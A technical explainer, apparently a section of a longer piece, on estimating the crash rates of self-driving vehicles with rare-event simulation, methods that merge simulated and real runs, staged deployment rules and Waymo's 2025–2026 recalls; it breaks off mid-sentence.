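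The training reward came from the variance of the estimate. A run without a crash scored zero, and a crash brought a penalty that grew with its weight. If the network collected its own training data, it could improve its score by avoiding crashes that were hard to estimate, and the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues therefore collected the data with a fixed rule that made the adversarial move 1% of the time at critical moments.

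For the 400-metre drives, the method needed an average of 91,000 runs to reduce the margin of error to 30% of the crash rate. Plain sampling needed 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. The method cut the number of runs by a similar factor at a simulated German roundabout and by a factor of about 940 for 25-kilometre drives.

The researchers also ran 234 million plain drives to check the result. At a crash rate of 1.58 per 10 million drives, these contained about 37 crashes. The adversarial traffic caused about 10,000 crashes in 3.15 million drives, a raw rate 20,000 times higher, but after weighting, the rate agreed with the plain result. This check is much stronger than most studies attempt, but with about 37 crashes it can confirm the overall rate only to within about 16%, and the rates for individual crash types less precisely.

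They then drove a real Lincoln on two test tracks among simulated vehicles, using the open-source driving software Autoware. The margin of error fell to 30% after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, about 100,000 times fewer than plain sampling would need. To make this practical, the researchers had simplified the traffic models. The car also received the other vehicles' positions by radio, so the test covered its driving decisions and physical response but not its ability to detect traffic.

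### Follow-up work by 2026

Members of the same group have since proposed an independent safety test based on the method. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version of Autoware through about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test track. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and Autoware's developers then fixed the fault.

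An earlier report on the simulator, *TeraSim* (2025), estimated that Autoware had 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. That ratio has since changed, more because the human benchmark rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles than because of the new estimate for Autoware.

The simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records, but this mainly shows that the researchers' adjustments worked. According to the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they make simulated drivers occasionally overlook nearby vehicles and adjust how often this happens until the crashes match the records. The program also chooses the critical vehicle by predicting when a human driver would crash, so it may test too few situations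 that are easy for people but hard for the driving software.

A system that crashes every 330 miles has little need for a rare-event method, since plain simulation would produce about 100 crashes in 33,000 miles. Commercial software is a harder test. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a self-driving truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, adding errors to the perceived position of a vehicle cutting in ahead. Two thousand plain runs produced no collision, which is still consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.15%. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs, did so in 3.1%.

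Neither figure is a failure rate, and Warner and colleagues don't estimate one. Most of the collisions found by adaptive stress testing followed similar patterns. Under the assumed error model, they were typically hundreds of orders of magnitude less likely than those from the generative model, so they would add almost nothing to a properly weighted estimate of the failure rate.

### Splitting and subset simulation

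*Monte Carlo & Rare Events* (Rubino and Tuffin, 2009) presents splitting, along with importance sampling, as a more efficient alternative to plain sampling. In basic splitting, the tester stops a simulation when it comes close to failure, makes several copies and continues each with different random events. If a tenth of runs bring the car within ten metres of a pedestrian, and a tenth of the continuations from there end in a collision, the collision probability is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

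Subset simulation applies this idea to the scenario's parameters. It breaks the failure into a series of nested events, each more dangerous than the last:

p = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(Eₘ | Eₘ₋₁)

The last event, Eₘ, is the failure itself. For a failure with a probability of one in a million, the procedure might go like this:

1. Run 1,000 scenarios drawn from the exposure distribution and rank them by a danger score, such as the smallest gap to the pedestrian.
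2. Keep the 100 most dangerous. The score of the mildest of these becomes the first threshold, which a random scenario passes with a probability of about 0.1.
3. Make small random changes to the survivors and run the results. Keep a change only if the scenario still passes the threshold, and reject some changes that make the scenario rarer in real use. This technique, Markov chain Monte Carlo, preserves the natural proportions among scenarios beyond the threshold.
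4. Continue until there are 1,000 scenarios again, including the 100 survivors, then set the next threshold in the same way.
5. Stop when the threshold reaches actual failure.

Six levels with a probability of 0.1 each give 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The first level takes 1,000 runs and the other five take 900 each, for a total of 5,500. If the runs were independent, each level would have a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. For a product of independent estimates, these add up approximately:

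relative error ≈ √(6 × 0.009) ≈ 23%

Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision. In practice the error is larger, because the altered scenarios resemble the survivors they came from. If this tripled the variance at every level after the first, the relative error would be 38%, and plain sampling would still need about 7 million runs to match it.

*SCARCE* (2026) credits Au and Beck with the rule for setting thresholds from the ranked scores, and notes that the number of runs needed grows with log(1/p) instead of 1/p, where p is the probability of failure. A one-in-a-billion failure would take only three more levels, for a total of 8,200 runs.

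Subset simulation can miss failures for much the same reason as importance sampling. If the first 100 survivors all involve late detection, small changes to them are unlikely to produce a case with an icy road. In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn that the chains of altered cases can become trapped in one region and give inaccurate estimates. They propose choosing the intermediate events so that survivors remain in several directions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling to cover several failure regions.

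### Choosing a method

All the methods can solve the one-parameter braking problem without ice, but at very different cost:

| Method | Runs | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 4,000 | 235% |
| Importance sampling, with a proposal fitted by cross-entropy | 3,000 to fit, 1,000 to estimate | 12% |
| Subset simulation | 4,600 | at least 19% |
| Plain sampling | 1.65 million | 12% |

Importance sampling is the better choice when the tester knows the main ways the agent can fail and can describe them with a few parameters. The runs in the final sample are independent, so many computers can share them, and the error is easy to calculate. However, the tester must be able to calculate how likely each scenario is under both distributions. Importance sampling also works on a test track, as Feng and colleagues demonstrated, because it never has to restart a run from the middle.

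Subset simulation suits problems with many parameters and no obvious proposal distribution, provided that the danger score rises gradually as the system approaches failure. If the system fails abruptly, the score may not rise beforehand, in which case the thresholds can't guide sampling toward failures. Basic splitting suits long runs in which danger builds over time, but it requires saving and restoring the complete state of both the simulator and the driving software. That is often difficult with commercial software and impossible with a real car.

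Companies already use some of these methods. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing, industry practitioners said they used techniques such as subset simulation but called scenarios with many parameters a key limitation.

Plain sampling is still the right choice when failures are common enough to count. It is also a useful check on the other methods. A tester who can't do enough plain runs to observe collisions can often do enough to observe near misses, and can compare their observed frequency with the weighted estimate. A large disagreement is a clear sign of a problem, though agreement doesn't prove that the collision rate is right.

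### More runs do not correct the simulator

Importance sampling and splitting both estimate how often the system fails in the simulator, under the exposure distribution the tester supplies. In the braking example, a million weighted runs would reduce the relative error to about 0.4%. But on a wet road that allows braking at only 5 m/s², the real car has 1.5 seconds for detection instead of two, and the collision rate is 55 per 100,000, about 12 times the simulator estimate of 4.5.

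A small error in the exposure distribution has a similar effect, because rare failures depend on its extremes. If detection takes 0.25 seconds on average instead of 0.2, the collision rate is more than seven times as high, even with perfect brakes.

Using a series of simulators can remove part of the error. *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities* (2026) combines splitting with a sequence of increasingly accurate models, and concentrates the sampling where moving to a better model could change whether a run counts as a failure. This moves the crude model's estimate closer to the most accurate model's estimate. The result still includes any error in the most accurate model, and correcting that error requires measurements from real tests.

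## Merging simulated and real results into one estimate

Testers can measure a simulator's error and correct for it by running the same scenarios in the simulator and in reality. They estimate the correction from a small number of these paired runs, then add many more simulated runs, which can make the final estimate more precise than one based on the real runs alone.

### Control variates

In Zhao and colleagues' illustrative case, 500 road scenarios included 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%, while 50,000 simulated scenarios gave a rate of about 2.85%. If the tester reruns the 500 road scenarios in the simulator and gets 20 near misses, or 4%, those scenarios were probably more dangerous than average, because 4% is well above the simulator's usual rate. The road rate of 3.4% is then probably too high, and the tester should lower it.

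The control-variate estimate makes this adjustment:

estimate = ȳ + b(z̄′ − z̄)

Here ȳ is the average real outcome in the n paired scenarios, z̄ is the average simulated outcome in those scenarios, and z̄′ is the average in N extra simulated ones. An outcome can be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, or a graded measure such as minimum distance. If all the scenarios come from the same exposure distribution, z̄′ and z̄ have the same expected value, so the correction adds no bias for any fixed b. This holds even if the simulator is badly biased. For example, if it reports every distance two metres too long, both simulated averages are too long by the same amount and the error cancels.

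The coefficient b determines the size of the adjustment. Let s² be the variance of the real outcome, t² the variance of the simulated outcome and r the correlation between the two in paired runs. The variance of the estimate is

(s² − 2b·r·s·t + b²t²)/n + b²t²/N

The first term comes from the paired runs and the second from the extra simulated ones. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best coefficient:

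b = (N/(n + N)) × r·s/t

Substituting this back gives

variance = (s²/n)(1 − r²N/(n + N))

Real testing alone gives an estimate with a variance of s²/n. Adding simulated results reduces this variance, and with unlimited simulated runs the fraction that remains is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between simulated and real results. That fraction is 0.19 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.75 for a correlation of 0.5.

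If 16 of the near misses in the example occur in the same scenarios on the road and in the simulator, r is 0.86 and b is 0.79. The estimate is 3.4 + 0.79 × (2.85 − 4.0), or about 2.5%, with a standard error of 0.42 percentage points instead of 0.81. Road testing alone would need about 1,900 scenarios to reach the same precision.

### Dividing a budget between environments

Simulated runs also cost money, so a tester with a fixed budget has to decide how many to buy. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger derived the best way to divide the budget among any number of environments in *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation*. Their method, multi-fidelity Monte Carlo, uses the control-variate estimate above.

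For two environments, let a simulated run be c times cheaper than a real one, and let k be the total number of simulated runs per real run, including the paired ones. Measured in real runs, the total cost is n(1 + k/c). The variance is (s²/n)(1 − r² + r²/k). Multiplying the two removes n, and dividing by s², the same product for real-only testing, gives the cost of reaching a given precision relative to real-only testing:

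relative cost = (1 + k/c)(1 − r² + r²/k)

This is smallest when

k = √(c·r²/(1 − r²))

and for a positive correlation its value is then

relative cost = (√(1 − r²) + r/√c)²

| A simulated run is cheaper by a factor of | Simulated runs per real run, r = 0.9 | Relative cost, r = 0.9 | Simulated runs per real run, r = 0.5 | Relative cost, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 28% | 6 | 84% |
| 4 | 4 | 78% | 1.2 | 125% |
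| 1.8 | 2.8 | 122% | No extra runs worthwhile | No saving |

If a simulator's results have a correlation of 0.9 with those of the slower test, the simulator has to be more than about 2.5 times faster to save any time. At a correlation of 0.5, it has to be about 14 times faster. The low-fidelity simulators in the SimFusion study were only 1.8 to 4 times faster than the detailed ones. They were useful for finding failures, but would save little or no time in estimating a failure rate.

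A track run can easily cost thousands of times as much as a simulated one. The price of simulation then hardly matters, and the correlation between simulated and track results limits how many track runs can be saved. The simulator whose results matched the track's 99.99% of the time had a correlation of 0.5, so it could save at most a quarter of the track runs.

A portfolio can include several simulators. Suppose a detailed one is ten times cheaper than the track and has a correlation of 0.9 with it, while a crude one is 10,000 times cheaper and has a correlation of 0.6. Adding only the detailed simulator reduces the cost to 52% of that of track testing alone, and adding only the crude one reduces it to 65%. Adding both reduces it to 43%, because runs of the crude simulator replace many runs of the detailed one. But an extra simulator can make the estimate worse if it costs too much for the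 information it adds. Peherstorfer and colleagues therefore compare every possible combination before choosing one, which is practical for fewer than about ten simulators.

They report cutting computing time by up to four orders of magnitude on engineering problems such as the bending of a damaged plate. The fastest substitute for the full plate model had a correlation of 0.998 with it, which is much easier to achieve for a smoothly varying deflection than for a crash. Less correlated simulators can still help if they are fast enough. *Multifidelity linear regression for scientific machine learning from scarce data* (2024) cites work in space-telescope engineering that used models with correlations as low as 0.38. On its own, such a model could reduce the variance by at most 14%, and would have to run about 26 times faster than the full model to save any computing time.

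### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a closely related method for combining a small set of measurements with many machine-learning predictions. In vehicle testing, the simulator's results take the place of the predictions:

estimate = z̄′ + (ȳ − z̄)

The second part, often called the rectifier, is the simulator's average error on the paired runs. If the system fails in 2% of the extra scenarios in simulation, and in the paired scenarios it fails one percentage point more often in reality than in simulation, the estimate is 3%. The confidence intervals are valid no matter how poor the simulator's predictions are, but poor predictions make them wider.

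This is the control-variate estimate with b fixed at 1, which is convenient but can waste information. If real and simulated outcomes have the same variance s² and correlation r, their difference has variance 2(1 − r)s². With unlimited simulation and a correlation of 0.9, 20% of the original variance remains, close to the 19% that remains with the best b. At a correlation of 0.5, fixing b at 1 doesn't reduce the variance at all, while the best b would reduce it by 25%. Below 0.5, fixing b at 1 gives a worse estimate than ignoring the simulator.

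A later version, PPI++, avoids this by estimating the coefficient from the paired runs. Its developers' claim that it always improves on using real data alone holds only for large samples. For small samples with normally distributed outcomes, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. Otherwise, the error in the estimated coefficient outweighs the benefit of the simulated data. The threshold is 0.24 for 20 pairs and 0.13 for 60.

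Using the same pairs to choose the coefficient and to calculate the estimate can also make the confidence interval too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 real labels and a correlation of 0.81, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the real labels alone. One remedy is to estimate the coefficient on half of the pairs, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. This removes the bias but raises the threshold for 20 pairs to 0.35.

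### Sim2Val on real driving

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested control variates on driving data at the chip company Nvidia. They used real drives and an internal simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes, including what the cameras would see if the car left its original path. The same driving policy, the program that decides how the car moves, controlled the car in both.

The intersection tests used 138 paired runs and 781 extra simulated ones. The merged estimate of the average distance to the nearest other vehicle had 82.9% less variance than the real-only estimate. Real testing alone would have needed 807 runs to match that variance. On curvy roads, with 75 pairs and 423 extra simulated runs, merging reduced the variance of the same estimate by 69.5%.

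The correlation at intersections was 0.995, so the number of simulated runs was the main limit on variance reduction. The variance formula implies that unlimited simulation would have removed 99% of the variance. The high correlation is less surprising given that the simulator rebuilt the same scene in which the real distance was measured. The outcome was also an average distance, which a simulator can predict almost perfectly without predicting which runs end in a collision.

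A second experiment combined cheap simulations, in which other road users follow fixed paths, with costly ones, in which they react. It used a measure closer to failure, whether the time to collision fell below one second. At intersections, the fixed-path and reactive results for this measure had a correlation of only about 0.43. To improve weak correlations, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the reactive result from all the fixed-path measurements and features of the scene. Across the two measures they highlight at intersections, the variance fell by up to 22% without the network and 35% with it. In scenes near long vehicles, where one measure had a correlation of 0.79 without the network, 350 pairs of fixed-path and reactive runs gave the same precision as 715 reactive runs alone. With the network, 303 pairs were enough.

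The method helped least with a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded speed. Over 200 paired runs, the correlation between real and simulated speed errors was 0.07, and the simulated results reduced the variance by only 0.3%. Training a network on 50 of the pairs raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 pairs for the estimate, so the net reduction was about 6%. Luo and colleagues calculate that 145 pairs would then match 200 real runs, and describe this as avoiding 38% more real tests. Including the 50 training pairs brings the total to 195, so the method saves about five tests.

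### SureSim on a robot arm

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects. Their method, SureSim, uses confidence intervals that hold for small samples and assume only that every score lies between 0 and 1.

The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. A robot trained only to put a tomato on a plate then tried to pick up each object from five starting positions. In the simulator, they ran 20 slightly different starts around each real one and averaged the scores. They did this because a single simulated run is a poor match for a single real one, since the robot's policy is partly random and small differences in placement can change the result.

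With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the correlation was 0.72, and the merged estimate reduced the number of robot trials needed by over 25%. The best coefficient could have reduced it by nearly half, according to the variance formula. The reduction was probably smaller because the coefficient was fixed at 1 and the interval was guaranteed for a small sample.

A more general robot policy, trained on seven objects, started from one of four positions. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.59, and the saving was over 20%. When the researchers removed the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. The robot, simulator and objects were the same, but most of the correlation had come from this position being hard in both simulation and reality. A correlation measured over a broad operating domain therefore may not hold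 in a narrower part of it.

### X4Val without paired runs

Pairing isn't always possible. To copy a real table of blocks into a simulator, for example, testers need to know exactly where the blocks are, which may require a motion-tracking system. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, replace the paired simulation with a neural network that predicts the real outcome from features of the scenario. The network can learn from simulations, other places or earlier versions of the system. The procedure is as follows:

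1. Convert all the data into a common form, such as numerical descriptions of camera images.
2. Train the network on the other data and on some of the real results for the system being tested.
3. Average its predictions over many real scenarios for which only the starting conditions are known.
4. Measure its average error on real results that it did not see in training, and add the correction.

In the last step, the researchers rotate which real results they hold back, so that each result is used in both the training and the correction.

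They tried the method in three settings:

| Test | Data for training the network | Scenarios without results | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-trained driving policy, tested on German roads | US results and some German ones | 86,848 | 15–20% |
| New version of a driving policy | 1,000 results from each of five earlier versions, and some of 200 from the new one | 257 | 38.4% |
| Robot arm stacking blocks | 5,000 simulated results and some of 100 real ones | 200 photographs | Consistent, but varied with the training split |

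In the block-stacking test, the simulated robot used a different policy from the real one. The network could still learn that some starting positions, such as those with blocks far apart, were harder than others. The driving tests are weaker evidence about real performance because the test of the new version used simulated driving in place of real results, and the German test measured the error in the planned path after three seconds, not the safety of a car following that path.

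The method needs no pairs, but it still needs real data. Both the held-back results and the scenarios without results must come from the conditions in which the system will be used. For example, a developer entering Germany can train the network on American drives but must correct it with German ones.

### Unrepresentative pairs

The correction is right on average only if the paired scenarios occur in the same proportions as in real use. Suppose a simulator misses failures in 10% of rainy scenarios and in no dry ones, and rain makes up 5% of driving. The correction should add 0.5 percentage points to the simulated failure rate. If half of the paired runs are in rain, prediction-powered inference adds five percentage points instead. The tester can fix this by weighting the runs to match how often each condition occurs in real use. But if all the paired runs are in dry weather, the correction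 is zero and weighting can't fix it.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real test data often favour interesting or dangerous scenarios, which breaks the assumption behind Sim2Val. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a simple safeguard for robot trials, which is to draw all the test conditions from one distribution and then pick at random which ones to repeat on the real robot.

The extra simulated scenarios have to be representative too. SureSim's came from a separate library of 3D objects because no large collection of real objects with matching models existed. If the simulated success rate for picking up those objects were five percentage points higher than for the real set, the estimate would be five points too high, and adding more of those objects would make it look more certain without reducing the error.

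### A simulator tuned on the test pairs

As with validation, the pairs used to measure a simulator's error have to be separate from those used to tune it, or the error will look too small. In an extreme case, a simulator with enough settings could be tuned to match all 60 paired outcomes. The correction would then be zero, and the merged estimate would be the simulator's own average, even if the simulator were wrong on every new scenario.

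Badithela and colleagues tuned the simulated lighting to maximize the robot's performance in simulation. This may make the simulator overestimate real performance, but the paired runs can correct for that as long as their outcomes did not influence the tuning.

### A changed system

The measured error applies only to the simulator and the version of the system used to measure it. Suppose an update makes a car's cameras worse at detecting pedestrians at dusk, but the simulator supplies perfect object positions. The simulated failure rate stays the same while the real one rises. A correction based on paired simulated and real runs of the old version will miss this change, so each update requires new real runs.

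Old results can still be useful training data. X4Val trains its network on results from five earlier versions of a driving policy but measures the network's error on results from the new one. If the new version behaves very differently, the network predicts badly and the variance falls less, but the estimate remains unbiased.

Studies that compare several systems can overstate how well a simulator will work for this purpose. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six robot policies on 90 matched sessions each, using a model that generates video of what the robot would do. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983. But that correlation is between averages for six policies, whereas the r in the variance formula is between individual runs of one policy. A simulator that reproduced each policy's success rate but picked the successful runs at random would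 have a perfect correlation across policies and none within a policy, so it would save no real tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction and warns that agreement across policies may not extend to new families of policies.

Even the correlation across policies can depend on a single policy. In robot data described in *AnyRank* (2026), it was high only because one policy performed very differently from the rest. Without that policy, neither generated video nor a small set of earlier real trials ranked the others reliably.

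### Too few real failures

The correlation between simulator and road verdicts is hard to estimate when there are few failures. In the near-miss example, the estimate depends almost entirely on how many of the 17 road near misses also occur in the simulator. If 12 did instead of 16, the estimated correlation would be 0.64 instead of 0.86, and the 500 paired scenarios would be as informative as about 840 road scenarios instead of 1,900.

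If the system fails only once in 10,000 runs, even 1,000 pairs will probably contain no real failure. If the simulated runs in those pairs contain none either, the simulator's measured error is zero. Prediction-powered inference then returns the simulator's failure rate, and a standard formula for the margin of error adds no uncertainty for the correction. By the rule of three, however, the simulator could still miss failures in up to 0.3% of runs, which is 30 times the true failure rate in this example.

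Badithela and colleagues chose their small-sample intervals partly to avoid this kind of false confidence. In tests that used one simulator as a stand-in for reality, they found that ordinary control-variate intervals could become less reliable as they added simulated runs. In *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) train a robot arm with only four real attempts per update. To address the same problem, their program monitors how uncertain the coefficient is and ignores the simulated data when the evidence for using it is weak.

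Graded measures, such as minimum distance, give more information per run than pass/fail verdicts, but their correlation can't replace the correlation between verdicts. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) explain in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* that estimating a failure probability requires the two environments to classify the same cases as failures. Suppose the minimum distances in a simulator and on a track both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. If the shortest 1% of distances count as failures in each, the correlation between verdicts is only about 0.54, and if the shortest 0.01% count, it is about 0.37. The largest possible saving falls from 81% when estimating the average distance to about 29% and 13% when estimating the two failure rates.

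For rare failures, Chaudhuri and Willcox consider it more effective to use the cheap simulator for importance sampling. The tester fits a proposal distribution to failures found in the cheap simulator, then draws cases from that distribution and runs them in the costly environment. Errors in the cheap simulator make the method less efficient but add no bias, as long as the proposal distribution covers every kind of failure.

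## Deciding when a vehicle moves from simulation to track to road

However precise an estimate is, someone has to decide whether it is good enough for the next step. Developers usually take a self-driving vehicle through five stages, each more realistic and riskier for other people than the last.

| Stage | Evidence that opens it | What testers learn | What sends the vehicle back |
|---|---|---|---|
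| Simulation | A defined operating domain, failure criteria and a validated simulator | Which scenarios fail, and roughly how often | Failures that a competent driver would avoid |
| Closed track | Acceptable simulated results | Real braking, sensing and delays, and the simulator's error | Results outside the tolerance set beforehand |
| Public roads with a safety driver | Track results close to the simulated ones | Situations nobody thought to simulate | Takeovers that prevented a crash |
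| Driverless operation in a small area | An estimated crash rate below a set limit, and a way to recover a stranded car | What happens when nobody on board can step in | A serious crash, or repeated failures of one kind |
| Expansion | A good driverless record, and evidence that the new conditions resemble the old | Rare failures, and the effects of new cities and weather | A cluster of similar failures, or a worse rate than before |

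When safety drivers take over during road tests, they prevent some of the crashes that testers want to count. Testers can recreate each takeover in a simulator and let the software continue without the driver. If drivers take over 40 times in 50,000 miles and two of the simulations end in a collision, the estimated rate is 40 collisions per million miles, about 21 times the rate of reported crashes among American drivers. This estimate has a relative error of about 70% because it is based on only two collisions, and it also depends on how the simulated road users react.

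California legally requires some of these stages. The California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that manufacturers must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service. Each test phase must cover at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use.

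Fifty thousand miles of driving can expose a poor system but can't show that a good one is safe. Even with no crashes over that distance, the true crash rate could still be as high as 60 per million miles by the rule of three, about 30 times that of American drivers. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere. Thirty-six companies have permits to test with a driver, according to the California State Assembly, but only six have ever received a permit for driverless testing. A company can also lose its permits, as Cruise did for both driverless testing and commercial service.

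### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted Regulation No. 185 and a companion global technical regulation on 24 June 2026. Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that under the global regulation, each country starts its own process to adopt some or all of the text, and must give written reasons if it decides it can't.

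UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. But the formal notice for Regulation No. 185, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will then take effect unless more than a fifth of them have objected. China published its own mandatory standard the same day, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

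Under the UN rules, a manufacturer needs a safety management system that passes an audit. In practice, this means documented procedures for finding hazards, approving releases and responding to incidents throughout the vehicle's life. The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on a track and on public roads, using credible test environments. The results must show that the automated driving system performs at least as well as a competent human driver.

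The manufacturer presents this evidence in a safety case, which has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft global regulation. A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones that testers can check. For emergency braking, the broad claim might be that the car hits pedestrians no more often than a competent driver would. That claim depends on the cameras detecting people in time, the brakes working on wet roads, and dangerous encounters being as rare as the manufacturer assumes. Track tests can support the claim about brakes but not the one about how rare dangerous encounters are, so an assessor who sees only track results can ask for driving logs as well.

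After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report on their performance, and the vehicles must store safety-relevant data. California's new rules similarly require reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. These events are more common than crashes, so they can reveal a problem sooner.

### Why the rules set few fixed pass marks

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted the rules, said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

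This choice has a good statistical justification. A car that passes 100 randomly chosen track tests could still fail 3% of the time, and regulators could hardly require the millions of runs needed to rule out rare failures. If the tests were published in advance, manufacturers could tune their software to pass them. A single list would also suit some vehicles badly, because a motorway lorry and a city taxi face different dangers.

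The main objection to safety cases is that the manufacturer writes the argument and chooses much of the evidence. Without fixed pass marks, two authorities could judge the same safety case differently, and under Regulation No. 185 other countries would generally recognise the more lenient authority's approval. GlobalAutoRegs lists a November 2026 guidance document meant to make authorities apply the rules more consistently. Such guidance can help authorities ask for the same evidence, but they may still disagree about how much is enough.

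Fixed tests are still useful as a minimum. A car that can't stop for a dummy in daylight shouldn't be approved, however strong its safety case. China may combine the two approaches. Its representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the UN draft with "additional and more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Neither approach removes the need to monitor vehicles after release. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, argues that the true test will come from operational experience.

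### How Waymo's cars returned to supervised freeway testing

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. Its cars had driven on California's freeways for years before it offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The rides began with a select group of riders, ABC11's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025) reported.

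This gradual approach didn't prevent a serious problem. Waymo's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes cars entering freeway construction zones. One did so in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April, after driving past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

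The filing also shows how Waymo makes decisions after a failure. Its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents. On 1 June its Safety Board asked for more information about how the cars performed around construction zones, and a week later it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and let remote staff help more when a car entered one. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

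The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. It also reports that three more cars entered closed lanes a few days after a further software update on 6 November. However, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dates an entry by three cars to 5 November. If this was the same incident, it happened before the update and isn't evidence that the update failed.

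On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Together the recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

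Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo continued driverless rides on ordinary streets while testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. The same car can therefore be at different stages in different parts of its operating domain. To resume driverless freeway service in California, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo has also narrowed the operating domain while developing a repair. For another 2026 recall, over flooded roads, NHTSA lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as the interim remedy.

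Waymo doesn't explain in its filing why years of freeway driving didn't reveal the problem, but one possible reason is limited exposure. If a car enters a closed lane once per million freeway miles on average, a supervised programme of 500,000 miles has a 61% chance of recording no such entry. A fleet that drives a million freeway miles a week would average one a week.

Failures of this kind also tend to come in clusters, because the cars run the same software and many can meet the same closure. The 13 entries that Waymo dated in its filing fell on three days, in groups of one, five and seven. If each group had a common cause, the effective number of independent failures is (1 + 5 + 7)²/(1² + 5² + 7²), or about 2.3. The relative error of an estimated rate would then be about 67%, compared with 28% for 13 independent failures. For the same reason, a hundred cars passing one well-marked closure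 without failure provide little evidence about the next closure.

Potter reports that Waymo says its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This figure can be true even if the cars have a dangerous fault in one type of scenario. Construction workers rely on drivers staying out of closed lanes, so regulators have good reason to act before someone is hurt.

### What a software update does to old evidence

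A software update can cause failures in parts of the system that its developers didn't change. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, describes an example. Waymo's cars already had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and those cars drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

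Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. The filing says this followed "successful validation" but does not describe the tests. The company knew of 12 police citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

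The effect of an update on the failure rate can be written as

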